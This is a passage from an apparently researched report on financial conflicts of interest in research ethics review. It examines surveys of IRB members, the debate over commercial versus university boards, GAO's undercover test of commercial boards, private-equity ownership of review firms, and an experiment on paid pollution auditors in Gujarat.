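David Rothman, a historian of medicine at Columbia University, wrote an editorial about the 2008 results. Contemporary Pediatrics' *Many Med Schools Lacking on Conflict of Interest Policies* (2008) quoted him asking whether it was naive to trust institutions to discipline their own finances. He expected a follow-up survey to find markedly different results if government regulation kept expanding, but the government never extended its rules to institutions. The inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services recommended that NIH do so, but HHS OIG's *Institutional Conflicts of Interest at NIH Grantees* lists that recommendation as closed and unimplemented in April 2024.

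There does not seem to have been a follow-up survey of the deans either. The closest substitute is the inspector general's 2011 report, which defined institutional interests broadly to include royalties, shares and gifts, as quoted in Policy & Medicine's *HHS OIG* (2011). *Managing institutional conflicts* (McCoy, Ward and colleagues, 2024) reports that the inspector general found written policies on institutional conflicts at 44 per cent of the institutions receiving NIH grants. It also cites a 2016 study by Resnik and colleagues, which found that only 28 per cent of the best-funded American research institutions had a publicly available policy and 15 per cent had set up a committee for institutional conflicts.

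The figures of 38, 44 and 28 per cent measure different things, so they do not show a rise followed by a fall. The first covers medical schools and the second covers NIH grantees of many kinds, and both include internal policies. The third includes only policies that an outsider could find. Definitions and methods also differ between countries. In Canada, a study of documents from 2005 and 2006 found institutional policies at 41 of 74 medical schools, hospitals and universities, or 55 per cent.

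More recent work has mostly covered other topics. The pilot described in *A new survey to evaluate conflict of interest policies* covered the industry ties of staff at academic medical centres, such as free meals, speaking fees and consulting. AAMC's *Measuring the Impact of the Public Health Service Regulations* describes a project begun in 2012 to track how schools handled researchers' own conflicts under the revised federal rule. *Relationships Between Academic Medicine Leaders and Industry* is closer to the subject of institutional conflicts, but it is based on a count rather than a survey. In 2017, 12 of the 19 largest drug and biotechnology companies reportedly had a director who also held a leadership role at a nonprofit academic medical centre.

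Haarmann, Kugler and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional conflicts of interest in health-related research*, reviewed 48 publications on institutions that provide healthcare. The newest was from 2022, and few of the empirical ones did more than present cases. The review excluded papers that focused on IRBs or on conflict policies, so it can't establish on its own that nobody repeated the 2008 survey. But in 2024 McCoy and colleagues still relied on that survey for medical schools, alongside the two later counts.

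### Industry ties among chairs and board members

Department chairs often influence the careers of the faculty members who sit on the IRB. For *Institutional Academic−Industry Relationships* (2007), Campbell, Weissman and colleagues surveyed chairs at the 125 medical schools and the 15 largest independent teaching hospitals. Of 688 chairs, 459 (67 per cent) replied, and 60 per cent of those who replied had a personal tie to industry. According to The Gray Sheet's *Industry-academic relationships*, 67 per cent of departments had ties of their own. Campbell called institutional relationships "as ubiquitous as individual relationships" in Harvard Gazette's *Study probes academic industry relationships* (2007).

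These figures count the people and departments that dealt with companies, not those that faced a conflict of interest over a particular trial. A chair who advises one company has little stake in a study of another's product, unless the companies compete. But ties are so common that a university would struggle to find senior people without them to oversee its conflicts.

In 2005, Campbell's team surveyed a sample of 893 IRB members at 100 institutions. *Conflict of Interest Policies at Medical Schools and Teaching Hospitals*, a systematic review by Fabbri, Hone and colleagues (2021), gives the response rate as 574 of 854 (67 per cent). The total is lower than 893 presumably because some of the people sampled turned out to be ineligible. Of those who replied, 36 per cent had financial ties to industry. HealthDay (2003) reported a higher figure from an earlier survey, in which nearly half of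 the medical faculty on IRBs consulted for drug companies. The two results are compatible because faculty make up only about half of board members.

Some respondents had a direct conflict of interest because their board had reviewed a study involving a company they had ties to, or one of its competitors. Of these members, 23 per cent never disclosed the tie to the board. About 65 per cent never voted on such studies, and 19 per cent always did. Federal rules bar members with a conflict from voting, so roughly a third had broken the rule at least occasionally. These percentages are less precise than those for all 574 respondents because they come from a much smaller group.

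### What improved by 2014

The team repeated the survey in 2014 with the same questionnaire. They sampled 1,016 members at 115 institutions, according to 2 Minute Medicine, and received 593 replies from 866 eligible people (69 per cent, according to Fabbri and colleagues). The results appeared in Vogeli, Applebaum and colleagues' *Industry Relationships Among Academic Institutional Review Board Members* (2015). The table uses the figures in MDedge's *IRB members and industry relationships*, except for the 2005 voting figure, which is 100 per cent minus the 65 per cent who never voted.

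| Board members' answers | 2005 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Had any financial tie to industry | 37% | 32% (not a significant change) |
| Received payment for attending meetings or conferences | 16% | 9% |
| Belonged to a company's speakers' bureau | 14% | 4% |
| Said their board had a written definition of a conflict | 46% | 63% |
| Did not know whether their board had a policy | 41% | 32% |
| Had a conflict and reported it to the board | 55% | 80% |
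| Had a conflict and always left the room | 38% | 68% |
| Had a conflict and voted | about 35% | about 25% (not a significant change) |

Board members had given up some of the ties that look most like marketing, while company funding for their research stayed about the same. Vogeli welcomed this because it meant boards had not excluded everyone who works with industry. Disclosure also improved a great deal. The voting result is more worrying, because voting with a conflict is what the federal rule most clearly forbids. A quarter of members with a conflict still voted in 2014, and the decrease since 2005 could have been due to chance.

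These findings all concern members' personal interests. A board could have reached 100 per cent on disclosure and recusal without any member knowing that the university held a licence on the drug under review. Progress on personal conflicts could even make institutional ones easier to overlook, because board members who have all been asked about their shareholdings may think the problem is solved.

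### Colleagues, departments and the limits of recusal

Board members also worry about more than personal shareholdings. *Members of the Same Club* (Klitzman, 2011) describes two-hour interviews with 46 people from 34 institutions. Klitzman, a psychiatrist at Columbia University, contacted the leaders of 60 boards, choosing every fourth institution on a list of the 240 with the most NIH funding. The paper gives the response rate as 55 per cent, although 34 of 60 is closer to 57. Most interviewees were chairs or co-chairs. Only seven were ordinary members, whom Klitzman recruited through their boards' leaders, and only one of the seven came from outside the institution.

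Several interviewees described loyalty to colleagues. One co-chair said that when an investigator came in to explain his study, the men on the board were so friendly that it was "like a *locker room*". She wondered whether a regional board with no personal relationships would be stricter. Rivalry can have the opposite effect, since some members may want to hold back a competitor. Klitzman warned against assuming that loyalty and rivalry cancel out, because a given board may lean one way at a given time.

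Klitzman called many of these pressures "indirect financial" conflicts, meaning that the gain or loss goes to a member's colleagues or institution rather than to the member. One interviewee said that drug companies would send more research to a board with a record of quick decisions, and that everyone benefits as long as quality does not suffer. The board's members in this example own no shares, but they know that the hospital wants the trials and may come to treat speed as part of doing the job well. This category probably fits a university's licence income better than either of the usual ones, because the money reaches members only through their institution's budget.

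Boards mostly relied on recusal, and members often judged for themselves whether to step aside. At one board, the chair reminded everyone to declare conflicts, and members with a conflict left before the vote but might stay for some of the discussion. Another board let them join the discussion but not vote. In one case, a resident (a doctor still in training) reviewed studies from his own department. The board told him he could recuse himself in case his superiors resented his criticism, but he chose to continue. He may well have been a tough reviewer, but the arrangement left a junior doctor to decide whether he could safely criticize his own department's studies.

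A reasonable argument against strict recusal is that it can deprive a board of expertise. One interviewee's board could not use a cardiologist who consulted for all the relevant companies, and nobody else on the committee knew the field. On another board, a member from the research group under review explained why a study that looked "a little crazy" made sense, although the board was still hard on the group's proposals.

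Interviewees were least sure how to handle the institution's own conflicts of interest. One said that the university had specific rules for faculty members' interests but none for those of the hospital or medical school, and that people were reluctant to raise the subject. The same interviewee described a case of direct pressure. Researchers wanted to use employees' health records to test whether lower-paid staff had the same access to care as better-paid staff. The president and administration refused permission, citing confidentiality, but the interviewee thought they were protecting the university from an embarrassing result. They had the power to refuse, and the case involved stopping a study rather than pushing one through. The interviewee added that a hospital's potential gains could also affect reviews, but gave no example.

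Boards also had trouble getting information. At one institution, a separate committee dealt with investigators' conflicts of interest and told the IRB only that it was handling them. Another board learned of a major conflict because it happened to share an office with the grants department. But one interviewee described the IRB as stricter than the medical school and free to require whatever it thought necessary.

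### Who tells the conflict office about a licence

The information problem persisted ten years later. Between February and May 2021, McCoy and colleagues interviewed 25 of the 43 administrators they approached (58 per cent), all responsible for research integrity or conflicts of interest at institutions among the 75 in America with the most research funding. Most worked in offices separate from the IRB. Those offices need to know about a licence before they can manage it or warn anyone else.

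Many interviewees described a basic tension with the technology transfer office, whose priority was to close deals. Some thought the relationship worked well because both offices served the same institution. Others said their colleagues saw them as an obstacle and involved them only when something had gone wrong. One administrator used to learn of a financial stake only after the university had booked the clinical trial and assigned an investigator, when changing the research was more cumbersome and caused delay. Another blamed a period of poor communication on staff hired from the corporate world, saying they did not appreciate how serious research on people is.

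When McCoy and colleagues asked what would help, interviewees mentioned communication with the technology transfer office far more often than better policies or committees. One said that their institution's policies were not the best but that good communication filled some of the gaps. This weakens the policy counts as a measure of independence, because a university whose staff talk to each other may handle conflicts competently without a written policy, and even an excellent policy may not prevent a university from learning about a licence too late. But arrangements that depend on good relationships can disappear when someone leaves, and interviewees at several institutions credited improvements to one senior official. The interviewees also run the offices that would gain influence from earlier notice, so their preferred remedy should be treated with some caution.

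### How far to trust the answers

Most of the figures so far come from people describing their own conduct or their institution's, and two checks help show how accurate such answers are. Campbell's group also surveyed IRB chairs. Harvard Gazette's *Policies regarding IRB members' industry contacts often lacking* (2009) reported that many boards did not require members to disclose industry ties. According to Relias Media's *Many IRBs may not know member interest conflicts*, all 47 chairs in one comparison said that members with a conflict never voted, but only 64.5 per cent of such members said the same of themselves. The chairs may have answered honestly, since a chair can't exclude someone over a tie the member has not disclosed, and 20 per cent of chairs had little or no confidence in their disclosure procedures.

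The second check compares survey answers with published policies. Fabbri and colleagues describe a study in which 90 per cent of responding institutions said they had policies on consulting, industry-funded medical education and speakers' bureaus. The researchers found such policies on the websites of 75, 65 and 75 per cent of the institutions, respectively. Some institutions may have had policies that were not online. The study had only 20 respondents, but the reported figures were higher than the website figures, as one would expect.

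Self-report also makes the improvement between 2005 and 2014 harder to interpret. Asking the same questions in both years removes some errors, but only if people were equally candid both times. By 2014 more members knew that their board had rules, so more of them knew which answer they were supposed to give. This could explain part of the rise from 38 to 68 per cent in the share who reported leaving the room, but I doubt it explains all of it.

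Non-response affects the absolute figures more than comparisons over time, because about two thirds of those sampled replied in each year. In 2005, 36 per cent of the members who replied had industry ties, but the true share could be from about 24 per cent, if no non-respondents had ties, to about 57 per cent, if all of them did. Percentages would mean little for the interviews, because Klitzman set out to generate hypotheses about how boards think. A sample of leaders willing to talk for two hours suits that purpose well.

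### Whether anyone decided differently

None of these researchers observed a board at work or examined its decisions. In the 2005 survey, 85.5 per cent of members believed that industry ties did not affect decisions inappropriately, according to Imaging Technology News. This is evidence that members were confident, but not that boards were independent, because people are poor judges of influences they don't notice. Nor does it follow that industry ties distorted decisions. Members who vote despite a conflict break a rule, but they may still vote as they would have without the money.

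Fabbri and colleagues looked for studies of how conflict policies affected research or teaching, and found none among the 22 they included. They do cite somewhat encouraging studies from a related field, which link policies on drug company promotion to less prescribing of newly approved psychiatric drugs and heavily marketed antidepressants. But researchers can count prescriptions, while a board's reasons for approving a trial often leave no such record.

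Campbell said that showing an effect on review would require a different method, tracing whether a relationship had played a part in cases that had problems. That would help explain individual failures, but it would again select the studies that went wrong. A better design would compare a sample of studies in which the university held a licence with a matched sample in which it did not. Outside reviewers who did not know which was which would judge whether the board had asked for the right changes. Researchers would need access to minutes and applications, and Klitzman expected even observing a board to be difficult, because it might insist on consent from all its members and from the investigators and funders involved.

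## How university boards compare with outside boards paid by the sponsor

A university can keep its own shares and royalties from influencing the review of a trial by sending the trial to an independent IRB, but the sponsor often pays that board. Minnesota's experience with a private board was mildly encouraging, but it covered only 12 studies. Nobody has properly compared the two kinds of board. The evidence consists of a 2006 debate, market and inspection data, one undercover test and some financial records.

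### The argument over who pays

*Should Society Allow Research Ethics Boards to Be Run As For-Profit Enterprises?* (Emanuel, Lemmens and Elliott, 2006) presents both sides of the debate. Trudo Lemmens, a health lawyer, and Carl Elliott, a bioethicist, opposed commercial boards. The companies that choose and pay such a board gain when it approves their studies and lose money when it delays them. If one board is too strict, a sponsor can go to another, so strict boards would tend to lose business to lenient ones even if no member considered money when reviewing a study.

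Their examples were less convincing than their argument. They cited press reports of a Miami testing company that sent its trials to a board owned by a company vice president's wife, and of a clinic owner who founded a board with his business partner and lawyer as members. These companies were in effect reviewing themselves, so the examples are weak evidence about a board with hundreds of unrelated clients.

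Ezekiel Emanuel, a bioethicist at the National Institutes of Health, replied that profit status is a tax category and doesn't indicate quality. He argued that university boards also have a financial conflict, because their institutions gain money, prestige and access to new drugs from research, and many of these boards charge companies similar fees. Their members also judge colleagues and often regard the work as an unpaid burden, so he thought university boards had the greater conflict. He did not mention licence income, which would have strengthened his case.

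Emanuel also relied on the enforcement record. Federal officials had suspended research at Johns Hopkins, Duke and other academic centres, but had never suspended a for-profit board. The FDA had sent one warning letter to a for-profit board and hundreds to boards at non-profit institutions. Four of the first eight organisations to receive full accreditation were for-profit boards.

Lemmens and Elliott agreed that university boards had conflicts of interest but did not think this excused conflicts elsewhere. They also challenged Emanuel's favourite example, the Western Institutional Review Board, whose president had collaborated with him on research, as Emanuel had disclosed. Bloomberg Markets reported that while reviewing studies for Johns Hopkins, Western had once used a panel made up mostly of alternate members to reverse a decision under pressure from a sponsor.

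The two sides disagreed about which kind of dependence does more harm. University board members work for an institution that wants the study, but its investigators can't easily take a refused study to a competing board. Commercial board members may never meet the investigator, but their firm can lose the sponsor's business. The two sides were closer on remedies. Emanuel wanted regional ethics organisations, separate from the researchers they review. Lemmens and Elliott pointed to the Swiss canton of Basel, which gave its boards exclusive jurisdiction so that researchers could not take a study to another board.

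### How the market grew

Commercial boards have since taken on much of the work. *Institutional Review Boards* (2023), a report by the Government Accountability Office, the audit office of Congress, found that independent boards reviewed 25 per cent of investigational drug research in 2012 and 48 per cent in 2021, the first year they reviewed more than university boards.

Speed was a large part of independent boards' appeal. Two of them told GAO that they took about 3 weeks to reach final approval, while two boards attached to institutions took about 18. This small sample fits a larger study by the research organisation RAND, which found an average of 44 days at university boards for studies that needed a full meeting. Slower reviews are not necessarily more careful, and some of the delay has little to do with ethics, because university boards consist mostly of volunteers and meet less often,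 and some universities also require a separate scientific review.

Federal policy has also increased the use of independent boards. Since 2020 the Common Rule has required a single board for much of the federally funded research that involves several institutions, and sponsors and institutions often choose an independent one because it has experience with such work. This requirement was meant to avoid duplicate reviews rather than conflicts of interest, unlike a university's own rule requiring an outside board when it has a stake in the research.

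The growth of outside boards may have done little for the trials in which a university has the most at stake. Officials at one hospital board told GAO that they might send later-stage trials to independent boards but kept studies that their own investigators had started. A university's own invention is more likely to reach its first patients in one of these investigator-started studies. If other institutions divide the work the same way, they send out the trials in which they have the least at stake.

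### Why the quoted shares differ

Descriptions of the market can seem contradictory because they count different things. The figures below all come from GAO's report.

| Share | What it counts |
|---|---|
| University boards 56%, independent boards 2% | Boards registered in April 2021 that had reviewed federally regulated research |
| University boards 42%, independent boards 48% | Forms naming a board, one for each investigator in a drug trial, that the FDA received in 2021 |
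| Independent boards 53% | Drug applications in 2021, giving each application equal weight however many investigators it had |
| Two companies, WCG and Advarra, 92% | The part of 2021 drug research that independent boards reviewed |

Most boards belong to universities, but independent boards review about half of drug research because a few companies handle a great many studies. WCG and Advarra together reviewed 92 per cent of the independent boards' share, or between 44 and 49 per cent of all the drug research in the data.

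These figures have weaknesses. Sponsors submit the forms voluntarily, and the data leave out medical devices and many biological products. FDA officials thought the pandemic had reduced university research in 2020 and 2021, which would exaggerate the change in those years. But the independent boards' share had been rising since 2012, so the pandemic can't explain the whole increase.

Lemmens and Elliott reported in 2006 that Western's founder said the board reviewed more than half of all new drug submissions. That is hard to reconcile with GAO's finding that all independent boards together reviewed a quarter of the research in 2012. The founder may have counted every submission in which Western reviewed at least one site, even if university boards reviewed the others.

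### Two firms and their owners

WCG was formed in 2012 when Western merged with another board, Copernicus, and it has since bought four more. Advarra was formed by a merger in 2017 and has also grown by buying competitors. Both belong largely to private equity firms, which buy companies, enlarge them and aim to sell them at a profit. *Private Equity Health Care Acquisitions February 2024* (2024), by the Private Equity Stakeholder Project, a group critical of the industry, lists Blackstone and a Canadian pension fund as Advarra's majority owners, and Leonard Green, Arsenal Partners and Novo Holdings as WCG's.

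Consolidation has left a sponsor looking for a lenient board with fewer independent boards to choose from, which should make it easier for each of them to refuse. But each of the two firms has a great deal to lose if a large drug company moves its business to the other.

Most of the 11 experts GAO interviewed worried that private investors' emphasis on profit or speed could make boards less attentive to harm. Three said that for-profit boards might be more inclined to approve a study to please a client. But one said that staff at these firms were well trained and that people trusted their reviews. GAO did not test these opinions. *Government Watchdog Report Reveals Conflicts of Interest and Flawed Oversight* (2023), from Senator Elizabeth Warren's office, went further than the evidence by presenting the claim that boards are "beholden to their clients" as one of GAO's findings.

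Warren's office, which had helped request the GAO report, also criticised independent boards for not routinely visiting research sites. Only two of the six independent boards in GAO's sample made such visits, compared with four of the five boards attached to institutions. No federal rule requires the visits, and the institutions' boards did not make them either when they reviewed studies for somebody else, so the difference seems to come more from distance than from profit. Any outside board lacks some of the local knowledge that an in-house board has, and a university that sends a trial to an outside board has to make up for that.

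### The undercover test

GAO had already tested commercial boards directly, as Kutz (2009) told a House subcommittee in *Human Subjects Research*. Between January 2008 and March 2009, GAO investigators made up a company and a device to help women heal after surgery, and asked three independent boards to approve testing it on people. The device resembled several that the FDA gives as examples of significant risk. The investigators chose these boards because their initial paperwork looked less burdensome than that of other boards.

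One board approved the study unanimously. It first asked for a consent form that a ten-year-old could read, and the investigators rewrote theirs using medical information from the internet. They had falsely told the board that the FDA had already cleared the device for sale. The board accepted this without checking the FDA's public database and used it as a reason not to assess the risk any further. Its minutes described the device as "probably very safe". The board never asked for the results of the animal tests that the plan mentioned.

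The other two boards asked such detailed questions that the investigators gave up. One asked to see the animal results, and its manager later said she had worried about infection and sepsis. The other asked to see the diagram the surgeon would use to record incisions, and voted unanimously to reject the plan. One of its members called the study the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board". None of the three boards questioned the invented researcher's forged medical licence.

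The result supports part of each side's case. As Lemmens and Elliott feared, a company could have started a dangerous trial with a single approval even though two other boards had found the plan unacceptable. But those two boards were also commercial, so dependence on fees does not always lead to approval. The one-in-three approval rate is not a reliable estimate of how often commercial boards fail, because the sample was tiny and GAO picked boards that seemed easy to apply to. GAO also did not send the plan to a university board, so we can't use the test to judge which kind is better.

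The investigators also set up a fake board and advertised "Fast Approval!" A real company sent it plans to add a clinic to a trial involving invasive surgery, and five others enquired. HHS registered the board and accepted it as the reviewer for the fake device company, which could then have applied for federal research money. HHS officials told GAO that three employees handled about 600 registrations and applications a month and did not check whether the information in them was true.

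ProPublica's *Reports Show Weaknesses in Oversight of Clinical Trials* identified the board that had approved the study as Coast IRB, in Colorado. Its chief executive, Daniel Dueber, testified at the same hearing, according to the U.S. House of Representatives' *Institutional Review Boards That Oversee Experimental Human Testing for Profit* (2009). Coast said it had trusted its members' professional credentials and had been mistaken "despite the best of intentions". It agreed to stop reviewing new FDA-regulated studies and to stop enrolment in existing ones, according to the FDA's *Questions and Answers on Coast IRB April 14, 2009 Warning Letter* (2009). Coast then decided to close, and CenterWatch's *Coast IRB to Close in Wake of GAO Investigation* reported that it had about 300 active trials to transfer to other boards.

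Coast's history counts against the argument that companies will avoid careless boards because a bad review can lead to lawsuits. The Scientist's *FDA censures lax IRB* (2009) reported that the FDA sent Coast a warning letter about its reviews in March 2008. A year later Coast still had those 300 trials, and it closed only after the undercover test became public.

### Few inspections and no measure of quality

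Emanuel's observation that the Office for Human Research Protections had never suspended a for-profit board by 2006 is poor evidence that those boards were good. The office, which oversees the Common Rule for HHS, told GAO that its authority over independent boards was unclear until 2018. It made no routine inspections of them before then and completed its first in 2022, when it found noncompliance. Emanuel's comparison of warning letters is also weak because it did not allow for the number of boards of each kind. In 2021 there were about 27 university boards for every independent one.

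Between 2010 and 2021, the FDA found problems serious enough for official action in 4 per cent of its inspections of all boards and 7 per cent of its inspections of independent boards. This does not show that commercial reviews are worse. The 7 per cent probably represents only a handful of cases, and the most common faults in the FDA's letters were inadequate minutes and missing written procedures, which do not measure the quality of a board's decisions.

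Inspections are also rare. The Office for Human Research Protections completed 88 in those 12 years, or about seven a year, while overseeing more than 1,600 organisations with boards. The FDA averaged 133 a year. Both agencies choose which boards to inspect partly by the number of studies each reports, and those numbers are unreliable. One organisation with eight boards reported their combined total for each board, which made it look eight times as busy as it was.

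According to the web page for GAO's *Institutional Review Boards* (2023), the FDA found in 2024 that independent boards reviewed about half of the clinical research it regulates but made up less than 5 per cent of the boards it had picked for inspection. It now plans to inspect independent boards at least once every five years. Doing the same for every board would take more than 300 inspections a year, about three times as many as it does now, so the other boards will have no fixed schedule. A university board that reviews its own institution's inventions could therefore go longer without an FDA inspection than an independent board.

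Neither agency measures how well boards protect participants. GAO found that this is because researchers have not validated a way to measure it, a board's contribution is hard to separate from the work of the sponsor, the investigator and the institution, and there is little money for such research. Federal officials once considered a national database of adverse events that might have let them compare boards, but dropped the idea after many commenters doubted the comparisons would be valid. A board that reviews cancer trials will see more deaths than one that reviews skin creams, even if both are equally careful.

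GAO listed some substitutes, including having members of other boards audit meetings and giving boards mock study plans with known ethical faults. The undercover test was a crude version of the mock-plan method. Sending the same flawed plans to a random sample of university and commercial boards would come closest to settling the 2006 debate, but GAO reported that such methods had not been widely studied. HHS held meetings on the subject in 2023 and 2024 but adopted no new approach. GAO still closed its recommendation as implemented, because it had mainly asked HHS to consult people and act "as appropriate".

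The main claims from 2006 are therefore still untested. Nobody has measured how often sponsors abandon a strict board, or whether university boards are more lenient with colleagues than commercial boards are with clients. Klitzman's interviews support Emanuel on loyalty to colleagues, but they don't measure how much that loyalty changes decisions. The closest controlled test of choosing and paying one's own reviewer is an experiment with environmental auditors in Gujarat, India.

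### When the sponsor's parent owns part of the board

Neither side in 2006 discussed a drug company's owner buying into the board that reviews the company's trials. Bogdanich, Kessler and Singer-Vine reported that this had happened at WCG in *How Private Equity Oversees the Ethics of Drug Research* (The New York Times, October 4, 2025). Swissinfo reprinted the article under the same title.

Novo Holdings, the parent of the Danish drug company Novo Nordisk, invested in WCG in late 2019, and two of its officials joined WCG's board of directors. Records that the reporters obtained under freedom of information law show that WCG reviewed 17 of Novo Nordisk's trials between 2012 and the investment, roughly two a year, and at least 46 in the six years after it, roughly eight a year. Most of the later trials tested new uses for semaglutide, the main ingredient in Ozempic.

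The investment may not have caused the increase. Ozempic went on sale in late 2017, and Novo Nordisk had good reason to run many more trials of its most valuable drug. Drug companies were also moving to independent boards in those years. It would help to know how many Novo Nordisk trials went to other boards before and after 2019, but the article doesn't include those numbers. The reporters established a serious conflict of interest, but they didn't show that WCG reviewed the trials badly. Its deliberations are confidential, so there is no evidence of how it reviewed them.

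WCG would not discuss its clients. In a 2021 filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission, it denied having a conflict, saying its commercial interests were separate from its ethics reviews, but it also warned investors that regulators might disagree. Novo Nordisk said it expected its partners to meet strict ethical standards.

Bogdanich and colleagues found a similar overlap at Advarra, which reviewed trials of at least 10 drugs in the portfolio of a Blackstone company that funds drug development. Blackstone said it did not make operational decisions for the companies testing those drugs, and Advarra said Blackstone had never tried to influence a review. Three former Advarra employees described quotas for processing consent forms, which Advarra denied.

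Both firms sell other services to the companies whose trials they review. According to the article, WCG now gets more revenue from helping companies run trials than from reviewing them. In 2020, however, ethics review still earned it more gross profit, $194.2 million compared with about $100 million from its other services. 尾鼻 quotes these figures from WCG's securities filing for that year in *US における Commercial IRB 調査*, a Japanese survey of the American market. A client unhappy with a review could therefore take both its review work and its other business elsewhere.

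This is almost the reverse of the Pennsylvania case, because the drug company's parent owned part of the reviewer. WCG's reviewers had no royalties to gain from semaglutide, but their employer's directors included officials of the parent. A university that sends a trial to an outside board for review therefore has to find out who owns that board.

Five of the six independent boards in GAO's sample barred people from the business side of the company from serving as reviewers, and some kept investors from seeing which studies were under review. Four of the five boards attached to institutions didn't let people who raise research money serve as reviewers. Federal rules don't require these safeguards, and some of GAO's experts said there was no evidence that they led to more ethical decisions.

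Fernandez Lynch and Rosenfeld (2020), in *Institutional Review Board Quality, Private Equity, and Promoting Ethical Human Subjects Research*, proposed non-profit boards. According to Penn Medicine's summary, these would be independent of research institutions but use efficient methods from business. Rosenfeld had himself run Western after its first private equity buyer took over. He told the Times that he had to do marketing and leave some operational decisions to others, and that the company asked him to leave after two years. A non-profit board would have no investors to satisfy, but its clients could still go elsewhere unless somebody other than the sponsor chose the board or paid for the review.

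### Sponsorship and trial results

Researchers have much better evidence on whether industry money affects trial results. In *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues (2017) reviewed 75 papers for Cochrane, an organisation that pools medical evidence. Drug and device studies sponsored by the manufacturer were 27 per cent more likely than studies with other funding to report favourable results on effectiveness, and 34 per cent more likely to reach favourable conclusions. The usual signs of poor method did not explain the gap, since the sponsored studies were about as sound on most measures and did better at concealing from participants and researchers who was getting which treatment.

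This makes it plausible that money influences research in ways that are hard to see in any single study, and the same worry applies to ethics review. But the Cochrane reviewers compared sponsors, not ethics boards, and did not examine how boards had reviewed the studies. A company may get better results by testing more promising products, choosing a weak treatment for comparison or leaving disappointing trials unpublished. A board could object to the weak comparison before the trial began, but would have little control over what the company published years later.

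A favourable result also doesn't mean that anyone failed to protect the participants, since a biased trial can be safe and a scientifically excellent one can be much too dangerous. GAO found that independent boards review a higher proportion of commercial research than other boards do, so counting favourable results by type of board would again mostly compare sponsors.

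## What theory and experiments say about reviewers paid by the reviewed

Existing boards differ in too many ways for a comparison of their records to isolate the effect of money. Experiments can come closer to isolating it by giving several reviewers the same work and changing only who hires or pays them. Researchers have done this with pollution auditors, forensic psychologists, accountants and students, though none of the experiments below used an ethics committee. A simple model helps interpret the results, because a reviewer's dependence can change a decision in more than one way, and a remedy for one may not fix another.

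### A model of one approval decision

This model is only an illustration, with made-up numbers, and not an estimate of how any real board behaves. Suppose a reviewer approves a study when

V + w(G − pL) ≥ pH

V is the study's value to patients and to knowledge, p is the chance that it causes serious harm, and H is the size of that harm. G is what the institution gains if the study goes ahead, and L is what it loses if the harm occurs, for example through a lawsuit or the closure of a research programme. The weight w is how much the reviewer cares about the institution's gains and losses, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as about everyone else's).

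Let V be 10, H 200 and G 50. A reviewer with a weight of 0 compares 10 with 200p, and so approves studies with a risk of up to 5 per cent. With a weight of 0.1, and an institution that loses nothing when a study goes wrong, the reviewer compares 15 with 200p and accepts a risk of up to 7.5 per cent. If the institution loses 1,000 when a study goes wrong, the reviewer also subtracts 100p, and the cut-off returns to 5 per cent. But if people trace only half of all harms to the institution, its average loss per harm is 500 and the cut-off is 6 per cent.

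| Weight on the institution (w) | Loss from a traced harm (L) | Share of harms traced | Highest risk approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Any | Any | 5% |
| 0.1 | 0 | Any | 7.5% |
| 0.1 | 1,000 | All | 5% |
| 0.1 | 1,000 | Half | 6% |
| 0.5 | 1,000 | Half | 7.8% |

Liability works here by aligning the institution's interests with the participants'. At a 5 per cent risk, a loss of 1,000 means an expected loss of 50, which exactly cancels the gain, G. With that loss, and with every harm traced, the reviewer's loyalty to the institution makes no difference. When some harms go untraced, loyalty matters again, and a very loyal reviewer (the last row) is slightly more lenient than a mildly loyal one who faces no liability.

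Deaths like those in Protocol 126 are hard to attribute to a trial, so harm from medical research is probably rarely traced to its source. An institution's losses can also be modest. Pennsylvania's settlement with the Justice Department was less than half the value of its Genovo shares when the company was sold, although the university had other losses too.

A fixed liability penalty will also be wrong for most studies, because the loss that cancels the reviewer's gain depends on the study. With a loss of 1,000 and a weight of 0.1, the reviewer is too lenient on a study worth 5 instead of 10, passing it at risks up to 3.3 per cent when it should fail above 2.5. The reviewer is too strict on a study worth 20, failing it above 8.3 per cent when it should pass at up to 10.

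The institution's stake changes the decision only for studies whose risk lies between the two cut-offs, which are 5 and 7.5 per cent when there is no liability. A loyal reviewer and a neutral one would both approve a study with a 1 per cent risk and reject one with a 20 per cent risk, so an inspector who looked only at such clear cases would find nothing wrong with the loyal reviewer.

Reviewers can give weight to the institution's interests without being bribed. They may do so out of loyalty to colleagues, hope of promotion or a sincere belief that the hospital spends its income well. Even a reviewer who gives those interests no weight can favour the institution by misjudging a study's risk. People tend to read unclear facts in the way that suits them or their side without noticing, which psychologists call self-serving bias. A reviewer who estimates a true risk of 7.5 per cent at 5 per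 cent will approve the study, believing the decision is right.

This second route matters because liability is much less effective against it. Suppose the reviewer has a weight of 0.1 and also underestimates every risk by a third. A loss of 1,000, which was enough to correct deliberate favour, now leaves the cut-off at 7.5 per cent, and the loss would have to reach 2,500 to bring it back to 5 per cent. In *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) call the gradual process that leaves professionals unaware of how far a conflict has compromised them "moral seduction".

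### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In Gujarat, India, factories with high pollution potential must send the regulator a yearly environmental audit. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment, run with the regulator, that changed this arrangement for about half of 473 factories, picked at random.

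The old system had safeguards on paper. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed false reports could lose the right to work. But factories reported paying about $480 on average for an audit that would cost roughly $800 to do properly at a typical textile plant, so many auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements.

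For the treatment group, the researchers assigned auditors to factories at random, and a central fund paid each auditor a flat fee of about $900. Staff from independent engineering colleges then visited the factories unannounced and repeated a random 20 per cent of the readings. In the second year the fee depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned about $1,050 per audit and the least accurate quarter about $700.

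The repeat readings gave the researchers an independent measure of the right answer, which ethics review lacks. Near the end of the second year they also took repeat readings at a sample of factories still under the old system. About 56 per cent of these were within the legal limit, but auditors had reported roughly 85 per cent as within it. The gap was wider for dust in chimney gases, where auditors put 7 per cent of readings over the limit and the true figure was 59 per cent. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' dust readings fell just under the limit, which made the factories look legal but not suspiciously clean.

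The new arrangements cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as legal at a factory in the treatment group than at one that had hired it directly. Better auditors joining the new scheme therefore can't explain the drop. Some false reporting remained, and auditors reported 39 per cent of the treatment group's dust readings as just under the limit, compared with 14 per cent in the repeat measurements.

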